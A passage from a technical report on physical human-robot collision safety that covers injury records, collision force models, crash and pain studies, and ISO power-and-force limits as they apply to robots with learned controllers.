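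| Wrong motion | The platform that hit a worker after something tripped its light sensor | The G1 that lost its balance; allegedly, the robot that punched a refrigerator |
| No stop, or a failed one | The arm that carried on working after it killed Williams | No clear case |
| Trapped body part | 25 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study | No case |

The table leaves out the girl in Xiangyang and the visitor in Tianjin because too little is known about how the robot moved in either case. In most of the deaths caused by programmed robots, either nobody had given a stop command or nobody had locked out the power, so the third row shouldn't be read as showing that those robots ignored a command.

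The empty cell in the last row does not show that the running case is safe. The humanoids in these reports were mostly performing or moving in open space, where a kick knocks a person away. An arm that sets parts down on a bench can press a person's hand against the bench, and programmed robots have caused many of their worst injuries by pressing or pinning people.

A learned controller mainly adds new ways to make a wrong motion. A programmed arm typically goes wrong because a component fails, someone enters a bad position or a signal arrives at the wrong time. A network can also go wrong when every component is working, because the scene differs from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, if a worker puts on gloves of the same colour as the parts, the network might reach for a hand. An engineer can't find that mistake by reading a program line by line.

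A learned controller can also make the other causes worse. The arm's path can vary from one pick to the next, so workers can't get used to it and are more likely to be in its way. The controller acts on slightly old images, so it may react late to a hand that has just appeared. If the arm does trap a hand, the network may move its target and make the arm push harder, which is the problem that Margolis and colleagues raised.

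A learned controller could remove some of the reasons people go near a robot. At least 12 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study (29%) happened while people were clearing jams, cleaning sensors or troubleshooting. If a learned controller lets a robot pick up a part that has fallen askew, nobody has to reach in and straighten it. Operators can also record training demonstrations by remote control from a safe distance, whereas a programmer with a teach pendant often has to stand close to the arm.

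The size of this benefit in a factory depends on how reliable the network is. If a robot failed at a workstation as often as Figure's Helix 2.5 did in its household trials, people would come within its reach more often than they do with a robot running a well-tuned program. A network could also learn to avoid hands, which would address the most basic cause of injury, a person in the robot's path, but none of the injury studies tests whether networks do this.

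### Why the records can't be compared as rates

Calculating an injury rate requires a reliable count of injuries and a measure of exposure, such as the hours people spend near robots. Even for programmed robots, the count is uncertain. The trade publication EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH figure of at least 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. The injury codes had no separate category for robots, so the count depends on which keywords researchers choose and how they define a robot. Keyword searches can also return deaths that robots did not cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker whom a robot arm crushed to death in February 2024 and an employee who died of natural causes.

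Annual robot injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped. That is plausible, but their study doesn't account for exposure, because it doesn't count the robots in use or the people working near them. Also, 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, when many factories closed for a time.

No one systematically counts injuries caused by robots with learned controllers or measures people's exposure to these robots. Incidents become known when someone films them or goes to court, so a bruised hand in a laboratory probably never enters the record. The settings also differ. A humanoid kicking in front of a crowd of children is riskier than an arm behind a fence, whatever controls them. If an arm run by a vision-language-action model injures a factory worker, the official report may describe it simply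 as a robot.

A rough calculation shows how long a comparison of deaths would take. The 41 deaths that Layne counted over 26 years come to about 1.6 a year. If an average of 150,000 robots were at work in the United States during that period, the rate was about one death per 95,000 robot-years (a robot-year is one robot in use for one year).

Even if robots with learned controllers have killed nobody so far, their true death rate could still be as high as that of programmed arms, about one per 95,000 robot-years, because a small fleet would probably have no deaths in a few years at that rate. Showing with 95% confidence that their rate is lower would take 285,000 robot-years without a death. Programmed arms would be expected to cause three deaths in that time, and the chance of seeing none when three are expected is e⁻³, or about 5%. A fleet of 740 robots, about the number that Figure had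 in operation in June 2026, would need about 385 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates could be compared far sooner if employers recorded which kind of controller was running and how many hours people worked beside it.

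## What makes a collision harmful

Programmed robots injure more people by striking them than by trapping them, but trapping causes most of the deaths. A simple model of a collision explains much of this difference and shows when a lighter, slower or softer arm would help the person at the bench.

### The peak force of a blow

The model treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, mR, is the robot's reflected inertia at the point of contact, moving at speed v. The other, mH, is the body part, which is at rest. The spring, with stiffness K, represents the tissue and bone that deform. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the peak force from the conservation of momentum and energy.

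The spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its highest. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is mR v/(mR + mH). The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the spring holds the difference:

½ mR v² − ½ (mR + mH) × [mR v/(mR + mH)]² = ½ μ v², where μ = mR mH/(mR + mH)

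A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/(2K). Setting this equal to ½ μ v² gives the peak force:

F = v √(μK)

The combined mass μ is always smaller than either mass. For a 4 kg robot part and a 4 kg head, it is 2 kg. With a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m, a cautious value for a forehead, the force of a blow at 2 m/s peaks at about 2,800 newtons. Doubling the speed doubles the peak force, while doubling the stiffness or the combined mass raises it by only 41%. Zanella and colleagues add that the peak is the same whether the masses then bounce apart or move on together.

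If the robot is much heavier than the head, μ is almost equal to mH. The force then approaches v √(mH K), which doesn't contain the robot's mass at all. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, compare this to running into a wall. At 2 m/s, it makes little difference whether a very heavy robot hits a person's head or the person runs head first into something that doesn't move. The three researchers, who worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), use an "inertial saturation coefficient" to express how close a robot comes to this upper limit:

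ξ = √(mR/(mR + mH))

For a 4 kg head, the coefficient is 0.71 for a reflected inertia of 4 kg, 0.97 for 67 kg and 0.999 for 1,870 kg. A 1,870 kg robot part therefore hits only 41% harder than a 4 kg one, though it is more than 460 times as heavy. If all 30 kg of the arm in the running example acted at the gripper, its coefficient would be 0.94. Halving that mass would reduce the force of a blow to the head by about 5%, while halving the speed would reduce it by half.

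### Crash tests with dummies

The DLR team tested these predictions with its own Lightweight Robot III, a 14 kg arm that KUKA later developed into a commercial product. At the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club, the arm struck a Hybrid III, a standard dummy for frontal car crashes, at 0.2 to 2 m/s. The team also tested three KUKA industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg on a simpler copy of the dummy's head. The four robots had reflected inertias of about 4, 12, 67 and 1,870 kg in the direction of the impact.

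The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which the car industry uses to assess severe head injuries. It is calculated by raising the head's average acceleration over an interval, in multiples of gravity, to the power of 2.5 and multiplying the result by the interval's length in seconds. The HIC is the highest value that any interval gives. *The "DLR Crash Report"*, in which Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues describe follow-up tests, uses a scale on which a HIC of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury and a HIC of 1,000 to a 20% chance.

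None of the robots came close to these values at speeds up to 2 m/s, where the estimated chance of a serious injury was at most 0.15%. The 2,350 kg robot reached a HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s. The spring model predicts almost the same increase, from 135 to 248. In the model, acceleration is proportional to speed and the duration of the blow doesn't depend on speed, so the HIC rises with speed to the power of 2.5. The 54 kg robot scored lower than the 14 kg arm because it had a breakaway tool mount, so only 1.4 kg took part in the blow.

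The light arm also struck a human volunteer without causing injury, at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s on the head.

A blow with a low HIC can still injure, because the criterion only measures how violently the head accelerates. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) had already warned in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that robots could break facial bones at typical working speeds. In the 2009 simulations, a heavy robot could break most of the bones studied at 0.5 to 1 m/s, and the forehead at about 2 m/s. These worst-case estimates imply that a forehead could break at 10 joules, whereas cadaver heads dropped on the ground usually did not fracture below 50 joules. Since force grows with the square root of energy, the estimated forces may be about twice as high as the real ones.

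The 2009 paper also described blows to the chest as less dangerous than blows to the head, but follow-up tests with a certified dummy, at speeds up to just over 4 m/s, produced different results for heavy robots. A blow to the chest lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head, because the trunk is heavy and the chest is soft, so the robot kept compressing the chest before the trunk could move away. At top speed, the 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots both reached the "very high" injury level for the chest, and the larger one moved from "very low" to "low" at 2 m/s. The neck reached "very high" only above 4 m/s.

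### When the person can't move away

A head against a wall can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues treat this as a collision with a body part of infinite mass, which makes the combined mass equal to the robot's. The peak force is then v √(mR K), which keeps growing with the robot's mass.

Haddadin and colleagues simulated each robot hitting a trapped head at 2 m/s. The table compares their results for the forehead with blows to a head that is free to move, calculated from the formula using a head mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m.

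| Robot | Reflected inertia | Free forehead, calculated | Trapped forehead, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR Lightweight Robot III (14 kg) | 4 kg | 2.8 kN | 3.5 kN |
| KUKA KR3 (54 kg, without its breakaway mount) | 12 kg | 3.5 kN | 6.9 kN |
| KUKA KR6 (235 kg) | 67 kg | 3.9 kN | 16.3 kN |
| KUKA KR500 (2,350 kg) | 1,870 kg | 4.0 kN | 86.3 kN |

The formula for a trapped head gives 4.0, 6.9, 16.4 and 86.5 kN, very close to the simulated forces. The simulated robots braked as hard as they could from the moment of contact, so braking apparently made almost no difference for the heavier ones. A real skull would break long before the force reached 86.3 kN. In the simulations, only the light arm left the forehead intact, and it could still break a trapped upper jaw at 2 m/s, but not at 1 m/s.

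The body part in the running case is a hand, and *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard effective mass of 0.6 kg for the hand alone. If the arm's reflected inertia is 30 kg and the hand's stiffness is 75,000 N/m, a gripper moving at 1 m/s hits a free hand with a peak force of 210 newtons and a hand lying flat on the bench with 1,500 newtons. The arm would have to slow down to 0.14 m/s to reduce the force on the hand on the bench to 210 newtons. Halving the arm's mass would reduce the force on that hand by 29%, but the force on the free hand by only 1%.

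Reflected inertia depends on the arm's posture, so the same speed can be more dangerous in one place than in another. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports impact forces for a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa at different distances, heights and speeds, and explains the pattern by changes in effective mass. The engineer therefore can't use a measurement taken beside the bin to judge how hard the arm would hit a hand on the bench. A programmed arm normally reaches a given point in the same posture every time, but a seven-jointed arm under a learned controller can reach it with its elbow in different positions, so the engineer has to look for the most dangerous posture.

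### Slow clamping near full stretch

A robot can also crush someone slowly. When an arm is almost straight, a large movement of the elbow moves the gripper only slightly, so a modest torque at the elbow produces a very large force along the arm, as in a toggle clamp.

An idealised arm has two rigid links, each 0.5 m long, and an elbow motor that can produce 100 newton-metres of torque. The force it can exert along the straight line from shoulder to gripper equals this torque divided by the elbow's distance from that line. The arm can push with about 460 newtons when the gripper is 10 cm short of full stretch, 1,400 newtons at 1 cm and 4,500 newtons at 1 mm.

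Haddadin and colleagues calculated when a rigid version of their light arm would break a trapped upper jaw, assuming the jaw breaks at 660 newtons. Without collision detection, the arm could break the jaw if contact began about 27 cm before the arm reached full stretch. Contact in the last few millimetres would not break it, because a jaw with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m must be pushed in 6.6 mm before the force reaches 660 newtons. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) would miss this danger because it is calculated from the head's acceleration, and a trapped head hardly accelerates.

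The real arm did less damage when Haddadin and colleagues straightened it against a dummy. The dummy's chest compressed by at most 12 mm, more than twice as far as in the arm's free blows but still within the tolerance. If contact began more than 80 mm before the arm was fully straight, the arm reached its maximum joint torques and an automatic stop limited the force. If contact began when the arm was almost straight, the chest compressed enough for the arm to straighten completely.

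An engineer can avoid the problem at the bench by placing the arm so that its elbow stays well bent wherever a person's hand could be. For a programmed arm, the engineer can confirm this just by checking the taught path. A learned controller may straighten the arm in a way that nobody demonstrated, so it needs a separate limit on how far the arm can reach.

### Why collision detection is too late for a fast blow

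When the light arm hit the dummy's head at 2 m/s, the force peak lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds. The arm detected collisions partly from the torque in its joints, which began to rise only when the peak was almost over, so Haddadin and colleagues also tried a nearly ideal detector, an acceleration sensor at the point of impact, and had the controller react within a millisecond. The injury values stayed the same because the motors could not remove the arm's kinetic energy quickly enough.

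The arm in the running case would have the same difficulty. Its motors can produce at most about 500 newtons at the gripper, as estimated earlier, which would slow a 30 kg mass by only 0.08 m/s in 5 milliseconds. Stopping from 1 m/s would take 60 milliseconds and 3 cm, and a hand between the gripper and the bench can't compress that far. A learned controller that sends 50 targets a second can't help either, because a blow to the head can start and finish between two targets.

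Slow clamping leaves the robot much more time to react. In a simulation of the light arm straightening at its maximum joint speed, the controller detected the contact when the outside torque passed 2% of the joints' maximum. The arm then backed away, and the force on the jaw stayed below 660 newtons. In the dummy tests, both reactions the team tried also reduced the force on the chest considerably.

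### The dispute over soft joints

If detection is too slow, a spring in the joint could perhaps protect the person without it. Haddadin and colleagues report that two groups, Bicchi and Tonietti and Zinn and colleagues, separately proposed compliant joint designs for this purpose in 2004. *Towards A Human-Centered Intrinsically-Safe Robotic Manipulator* (Zinn, Khatib and colleagues, 2002) had already presented a drive meant to make an arm inherently safe without giving up performance.

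Gearing multiplies the inertia of a motor's rotor, which can make a collision worse. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares several current arms and finds that this inertia more than doubles the effective mass of those with high gear ratios. If the transmission is rigid, a person hit by the arm feels the links and the rotors together. A compliant transmission has a soft spring between the rotor and the link, which lets the link slow down while the rotor keeps turning, so the rotor adds little to the impact.

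A soft joint can reduce the peak force of a collision most in an arm with very light links and heavy gearing. Suppose the links have an effective mass of 4 kg and the rotors add another 4 kg. According to the collision formula, isolating the rotors completely would lower the peak force on a free 4 kg head by 13%, and on a trapped head by 29%. If the links had an effective mass of 0.5 kg and the rotors added 5 kg, the peak force on the free head would fall by 56%.

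The DLR team accepted that a spring can isolate the motor, but found that its own arm was already flexible enough to do so. The flexibility came mainly from the gears and torque sensors in the joints. When the team simulated the head blow with three joint stiffnesses, the HIC was 28.8 each time, and the peak force hardly changed.

A rough calculation shows why. In the earlier example, a 4 kg robot part hits a 4 kg head at 2 m/s, and the force peaks after 2.2 milliseconds, when the link is only 0.8 mm behind the motor. If the joint's stiffness at the gripper is 100,000 N/m, the joint is adding about 80 newtons, or 3% of the 2,800 newtons on the head, so even an infinitely soft joint could remove only that 3%.

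The result would be different for a softer body part. If its stiffness were 10,000 N/m, the collision would last ten times as long and the link would tend to fall about 8 mm behind the motor. The same joint could then push with several hundred newtons, while the link alone would cause a peak of only about 280 N. The joint's effect therefore depends on its stiffness relative to whatever the robot hits. Haddadin and colleagues acknowledge that softer joints might reduce the force on body parts such as a person's arm. They also exclude very stiff, heavy industrial robots from their conclusion, and their simulation covered motion along only one line.

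They also point out an error in the 2004 work. Both groups had initially calculated the HIC with acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. The formula raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so the result was about 300 times too high. The error doesn't change which of two joints is safer, but it greatly exaggerates the risk of brain injury from either.

A spring can even make a collision worse, because it stores energy as the arm moves and can release it to swing the link faster than the motor could alone. A link that moves 30% faster hits 30% harder, and its HIC nearly doubles. For this reason, Haddadin and colleagues argue that a compliant joint can be more dangerous than a stiff one when the arm moves at its maximum speed. If a separate safety system keeps the link below a fixed speed, the spring no longer has this disadvantage.

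Soft joints do help to protect the robot. In the dummy tests at 1 m/s and above, the light arm's joint torques exceeded their specified maximum for several milliseconds, and a softer joint would have lowered them. But *The Nonsmooth Impact Direction (NSID) of Robotic Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that an impact can still jolt the motors of a flexible-joint robot if the motion of the links and the rotors is coupled in certain ways. In the same model, the sudden change in the links' speed depends on how fast the links were moving, not on the motors' speed, which supports the DLR team's account of the first instant of a blow.

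Morgan and colleagues favour reducing the arm's real mass. AthenaZero, their two-armed robot, uses low gear ratios and has many of its motors close to the body, which gives it an effective mass similar to that of a human arm, for which they cite 2.76 kg. Unlike a spring near the tip, this also makes the arm light for someone who bumps into its elbow or upper arm. The drawbacks are a weaker static grip on heavy loads and less natural stiffness. They add that software can't replace low mass, because a controller can make an arm feel lighter only after it has measured a contact force, so the first impact still depends on the physical inertia. The same applies to a network trained to yield, which can soften the push that follows but can't make the arm lighter in the first few milliseconds.

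### Skin, fingers and sharp edges

The model with two masses and a spring gives the force of a blow but not its distribution over the skin. In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties*, Park, Haddadin and colleagues modelled the stress in the scalp and skull when a rounded robot part hits a head, and compared the forces with cadaver experiments. A flatter surface increases the total force but reduces the stress, because the force acts on a larger area. Like the force, the stress levels off as the robot's mass increases. They conclude that speed matters most for a robot with a reflected inertia above 10 kg and a surface radius above 5 cm.

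Later research has moved from severe head injuries towards the bruises and cuts that people working with robots are more likely to suffer. *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, an overview from the Technical University of Munich, describes an injury database and algorithms that use such data to control a robot's motion in real time. In two studies published in 2024, Kirschner and colleagues used pig feet as stand-ins for human hands and fingers and struck them with sharp objects at a right angle. In 2026 they added glancing blows, swinging a weighted pendulum at the feet in 1,080 trials at 1 to 2 m/s. A second pendulum carried each foot and let it recoil as a hand and arm would. The tip of the striking pendulum was a right-angled wedge, an unfinished edge or a metal sheet 1.6 mm thick.

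The wedge caused no cuts or abrasions below 2.68 joules of kinetic energy, the sheet none below 1.10 joules and the edge none below 0.78 joules. Injuries were more frequent at 70 degrees (a calculated probability of 19%) than at 45 degrees (11%). These glancing blows took more than twice as much energy to cause an injury as the perpendicular blows in an earlier study.

The figure for the edge is not a safe lower limit. The lightest pendulum with this tip had an effective mass of 1.43 kg, so it carried about 0.7 joules at 1 m/s. A few cuts occurred even at the lowest settings, and gentler blows, which the researchers did not test, might also cut the skin. Pig skin is also tough, and the researchers assume that human hands tolerate no more than the pig feet did.

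A 30 kg arm has 0.78 joules of kinetic energy at only 0.23 m/s. A limit based on this figure would probably be too strict for a hand that can move away, because a heavy arm passes only a small part of its energy to a light hand. A hand flat on the bench absorbs nearly all the energy that the motors don't remove. Parts with unfinished edges may therefore need deburring or a different grip, even if a blunt gripper would be safe at the same speed.

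## Setting force and speed limits for contact

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a method for using the physics of a collision to set an arm's speed, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Under this method, called power and force limiting, a moving arm may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for the body part concerned. The main alternative is to keep the arm far enough away that it can stop before contact, but this would halt it for most of the shift at a bench where hands are always near the gripper.

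ISO (2025) moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for industrial robot applications. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), power and force limiting is now binding in the standard, but the tables of limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. Like OSHA, ISO now uses "collaborative" only for the whole application, so the engineer has to assess the gripper, workpiece and bench as well as the arm.

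### From a body region to a speed

The engineer begins by listing the body parts the robot could touch. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), suggests considering people who reach in by reflex, lean over to watch or try to catch a falling part. The layout should rule out contact with the head, and if clamping is unavoidable, only a hand or arm should be at risk. In the running example, the main concern is the back of a hand.

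The next step is to decide whether the hand could recoil from the robot. ISO classes a contact as transient if the body part can recoil, and as quasi-static if the robot can clamp it against something. Contact with a hand in the air above the bench would be transient, while contact with a hand flat on the bench would be quasi-static.

DGUV's table, which ISO adopted for the 2016 specification, limits force to 140 newtons on a clamped hand and 280 newtons on a hand that is struck but free to move. The pressure limit for clamping is 190 N/cm² on the back of the non-dominant hand and 200 N/cm² on the back of the dominant one, and it also doubles when the hand is free. A contact must meet both the force and pressure limits. If 140 newtons is spread evenly over the skin, the contact area must be at least 0.74 cm² to keep the pressure within 190 N/cm². DGUV notes that tools and parts usually have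 edges, so pressure tends to be the stricter limit in clamping.

The specification's speed formula is the peak-force formula from the two-mass collision model, solved for speed:

v ≤ (F/√k) × √(1/mR + 1/mH)

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part, which DGUV gives as 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) for the hand. The hand's mass, mH, is 0.6 kg. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass, mR, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload, so an arm with 30 kg of moving mass and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 15 kg. The 1/mH term drops out for a hand clamped on the bench, as it did for the trapped head.

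Free hand: v ≤ (280/√75,000) × √(1/15 + 1/0.6) = 1.35 m/s

Clamped hand: v ≤ (140/√75,000) × √(1/15) = 0.13 m/s

The allowed speed is about ten times as high for a free hand as for a trapped one. The difference in force limits accounts for a factor of two, and the difference in mass accounts for a factor of 5.1. The combined mass is 0.58 kg for the free hand and 15 kg for the trapped one, or 26 times as much, and the allowed speed is inversely proportional to the square root of that mass.

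The higher force limit applies during the first half-second of a contact and the lower one after that. In an intermediate case, where the arm reliably backs off within half a second, the first peak on a hand against the bench may reach 280 newtons, and the formula allows a speed of 0.26 m/s.

The calculated speed limit is accurate only if the value for the arm's mass is accurate. With a 2 kg part in the gripper, the limit for a clamped hand falls to 0.12 m/s. If all 30 kg acted at the gripper, as in an earlier example, the limit would be 0.09 m/s. The formula also accounts only for the arm's momentum. An arm whose motors can push with 500 newtons can exceed 140 newtons however slowly it moves, so it also needs a monitored force limit.

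The time lost depends on where the arm slows down. Moving the whole metre from bin to bench at 0.13 m/s would take 7.7 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds at a top speed of 1 m/s. If the arm slows down only for the last 10 cm, the move takes about 1.9 seconds. This requires a layout in which the arm can hit nothing more vulnerable than a free hand during the faster part of the move.

### Measuring the contact

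The engineer then has to test the calculated speed on the real arm. In DGUV's procedure, the engineer fixes a measuring device where the hand would be and drives the arm into it, with the real tool and part. For a hand, the device has a 75 N/mm spring under a 7 mm rubber pad, and it records force and pressure. If the force is too high, the engineer lowers the speed or the arm's force limit. If the pressure remains too high, the gripper or part needs rounder edges, padding or a larger surface.

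A speed or force limit counts in this test only if it is a safety function. The engineer must switch off any other limit or assume the worst case, such as the arm's top speed.

The device stays fixed even when the test represents a free blow. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it makes the test much stricter than the formula because the device can't recoil as a hand does. At 1.35 m/s, an effective mass of 15 kg would hit the device with well over 1,000 newtons. An engineer who wants to use the higher speed therefore has to justify a correction for recoil. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) cites a separate ISO document on measuring such contacts, ISO/PAS 5672 (2023).

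*Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from DGUV's research institute, IFA, gives an example much like the running case. An engineer reduces the arm's speed, sets it to detect contacts above 50 newtons, and measures contact force and pressure with a stiff device and a softer one. On the stiff device, the limits for contact with a hand are 250 newtons and 205 N/cm². If the readings are higher, the engineer lowers the monitored speed and repeats the test. IFA adds that many applications exceed the limits unnecessarily because of wrongly set safety parameters.

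For *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues made 934 measurements with a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, driving each arm straight down onto a measuring device at 0.20 to 0.40 m/s. The UR10e has about 30 kg of moving mass, like the arm in the running case. Measurement matters because, at the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. It tended to be highest low down and close to the base.

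At 0.30 m/s, the specification's formula gives 318 newtons for the UR10e at every position. The equation Svarny and colleagues fitted to their data gives about 450 newtons at a point 61 cm out from the base and 14 cm above it, but only 210 newtons at 89 cm out and 46 cm up. At the nearer point, even the slowest speed they tested, 0.20 m/s, produces about 330 newtons, which is above the limit for a free blow, although the formula would allow 0.26 m/s. An arm bolted to the bench would put parts down at about the height of the nearer point, so the engineer in the running case shouldn't assume that 0.13 m/s is safe.

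The formula is too strict at some positions. At 80 cm out and 40 cm up, the UR10e could move at 0.16 m/s, and the iiwa at 0.20 m/s, without exceeding 140 newtons. *Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024), a set of lecture slides by one of the researchers, describes the model as a worst case because it assumes that the body part absorbs all the energy. But measured forces can be higher than the model predicts, probably in part because half the moving mass is a poor estimate of the effective mass in some postures.

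The two arms also behaved differently after the impact. The UR10e's controller made it bounce off, so the contact was brief even though the device was fixed to the table. The iiwa oscillated and kept pressing. The UR10e could therefore fall under the higher limit of 280 newtons, which would allow it to move at 0.36 m/s at the farther point, while the iiwa would have to meet the 140-newton limit. The mass and speed terms in the formula do not account for this difference.

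Svarny and colleagues propose fitting a similar equation for each workstation from 27 combinations of position and speed. Their own equations underestimated the measured force by at most 4% for the UR10e and 9% for the iiwa, so they suggest adding 10% to each prediction. They don't expect an equation to hold for a different robot, impact direction or arm posture.

### The pain studies behind the limits

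The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a metal block against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people until the pressure began to hurt. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes the block's surface as flat, with an area of 1.4 cm² and edges rounded to a radius of 2 mm.

The force limits come from a review of 180 publications. DGUV set them below the threshold for the mildest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to classify injuries. The doubling of these limits for free blows also comes from earlier publications. ISO noted in the 2016 specification that it expected the values to change.

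*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports three studies that the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, ran from 2015 to 2019 to provide better limits. More than 100 volunteers took part. To test clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer's skin. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pressed a switch that made the rod recoil. To test blows, the supervisor released a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg from gradually greater heights until the volunteer said "stop". Straps held the body part in place. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, so they couldn't tense their muscles before contact.

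The median pain threshold on the back of the non-dominant hand, measured with a blunt foam probe, was 107 newtons for clamping and 188 newtons for a blow. The proposed limits are higher than these medians because Behrens and Pliske followed DGUV's practice of using the third quartile, the value below which three-quarters of the measured thresholds lie. For the back of the hand, the proposed limits are 140 newtons for clamping, the same as the existing limit, and 250 newtons for a blow, slightly below the existing limit for a blow. The table compares the proposed and existing force limits, in newtons, at several points on the body.

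| Body location | Clamping, ISO/TS 15066 | Clamping, Behrens and Pliske | Blow, ISO/TS 15066 | Blow, Behrens and Pliske |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 | 140 | 280 | 250 |
| Pad of the non-dominant forefinger | 140 | 160 | 280 | 410 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 320 | 170 |
| Chest muscle | 140 | 60 | 280 | 120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 50 | None set | 70 |

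The old limits therefore fit the hand fairly well but look too high for the forearm and trunk. An engineer who has checked only the gripper coming down on a hand should also consider whether the robot's elbow could hit the worker in the chest.

Behrens and Pliske also repeated the Mainz tests on a control group of 11 people. Pain began at similar forces in both studies, but at lower pressures at most points in the new one. The resulting limit for the pad of the non-dominant forefinger is 80 N/cm² instead of 270, while the limit for the back of the same hand hardly changes. Behrens and Pliske could not fully explain the difference. They recommend their lower values and note that a 2019 South Korean study produced similar results. Until someone resolves this, an engineer whose arm could clamp a fingertip has good reason to use the lower pressure limit.

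The stiffness values in the formula are uncertain too. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) used the Fraunhofer data to estimate a stiffness of 48 N/mm for the back of the hand and 89 N/mm for the end joint of the forefinger. The specification uses 75 N/mm for both. With a force limit of 140 N, the new estimates would allow 0.16 m/s for the back of the hand and 0.12 m/s for the finger joint. They warn that using new force limits with old stiffness values would give wrong results.

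### Objections to the limits

Svarny and colleagues report that many people in the field consider the limits too strict. The usual argument is that a contact can hurt without causing injury, so a limit that prevents injury could allow higher speeds. But not all the evidence supports a higher limit. Svarny and colleagues cite a pigskin study that proposed a single threshold of 100 newtons for minor injuries, which is below the present limit for a clamped hand.

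The limits are also less cautious than the phrase "pain threshold" suggests. They are set at the third quartile, so three-quarters of the measured thresholds fall at or below them. In one test on the back of the non-dominant hand, pain began at 21 newtons. A worker may experience the same contact many times, whereas a volunteer agrees to a few tests. A margin between pain and injury also protects the worker when the real force exceeds the calculated one, as it did by 40% at the nearer point in the UR10e example. Zanella and colleagues describe newer experiments that measure the onset of pain separately from the most pain a person will tolerate, which would at least let ISO choose openly which of the two to base its limits on.

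Low speed is a serious drawback for a factory, but much of the slowdown is avoidable. The calculation for the running case shows how much time the arm saves by slowing down only near the bench. A better model can also help. Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022), in *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*, added the arm's sensitivity to collisions to the specification's model and checked the result against collisions with an ABB CRB15000. An engineer can also remove the clamping hazard altogether, for example by having the arm drop parts down a short chute so the gripper never comes close to the bench.

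The volunteers were healthy adults of working age, and doctors excluded anyone with a condition that might make the tests risky or distort the results. The ISO standard has roughly the same scope, as it excludes places where the public or non-working adults have access. The limits therefore cannot be relied on to protect the children who watched humanoids perform in Xinjiang and Hubei. Even in a factory, some workers have injured hands or fragile skin, and DGUV tells employers to consider the operator's health when they assess the workplace.

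Sharp parts are the most serious problem for the running case. In the Fraunhofer tests, the third-quartile force for clamping the back of the non-dominant hand was 143 newtons with the blunt probe but only 56 with a 14 mm wide metal block with rounded edges. In the formula, 56 newtons corresponds to a speed of 0.05 m/s. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a smaller difference for blows to the shoulder muscle, with thresholds of 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder.

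The pressure limit is meant to cover such shapes, but a pain study with rounded metal is of little use for judging a burr that can cut skin at a force too low to hurt much beforehand. DGUV considers large, angular or heavy parts unsuitable for power and force limiting. The survey also found no standard for pinching and crushing by multi-fingered robot hands, which can trap a person's finger even when the arm isn't moving.

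### Applying the limits to a learned controller

A taught path gives the engineer most of the information this method needs, including how fast the gripper descends, which side of the part faces down and how the robot's elbow bends at the bench. DGUV allows the engineer to measure only a few selected contacts if the application and its paths are well prepared.

A learned controller supplies none of this in advance. If it sends 50 position targets a second, a speed of 0.13 m/s corresponds to 2.6 mm between targets, and the format of an action chunk doesn't prevent a larger step. An engineer who has seen only slow descents in testing still can't use the highest observed speed in the formula, because the network may later produce a faster one. The speed used in the formula has to come from a monitored limit that holds whatever the network commands.

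The formula can be used without a fixed path. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it to cap the speed of a robot that recalculates its path while moving. The cap still depends on the force limit, stiffness and mass for a particular contact, so the engineer must either know which body part the robot could hit or use the strictest values among all the parts it might hit.

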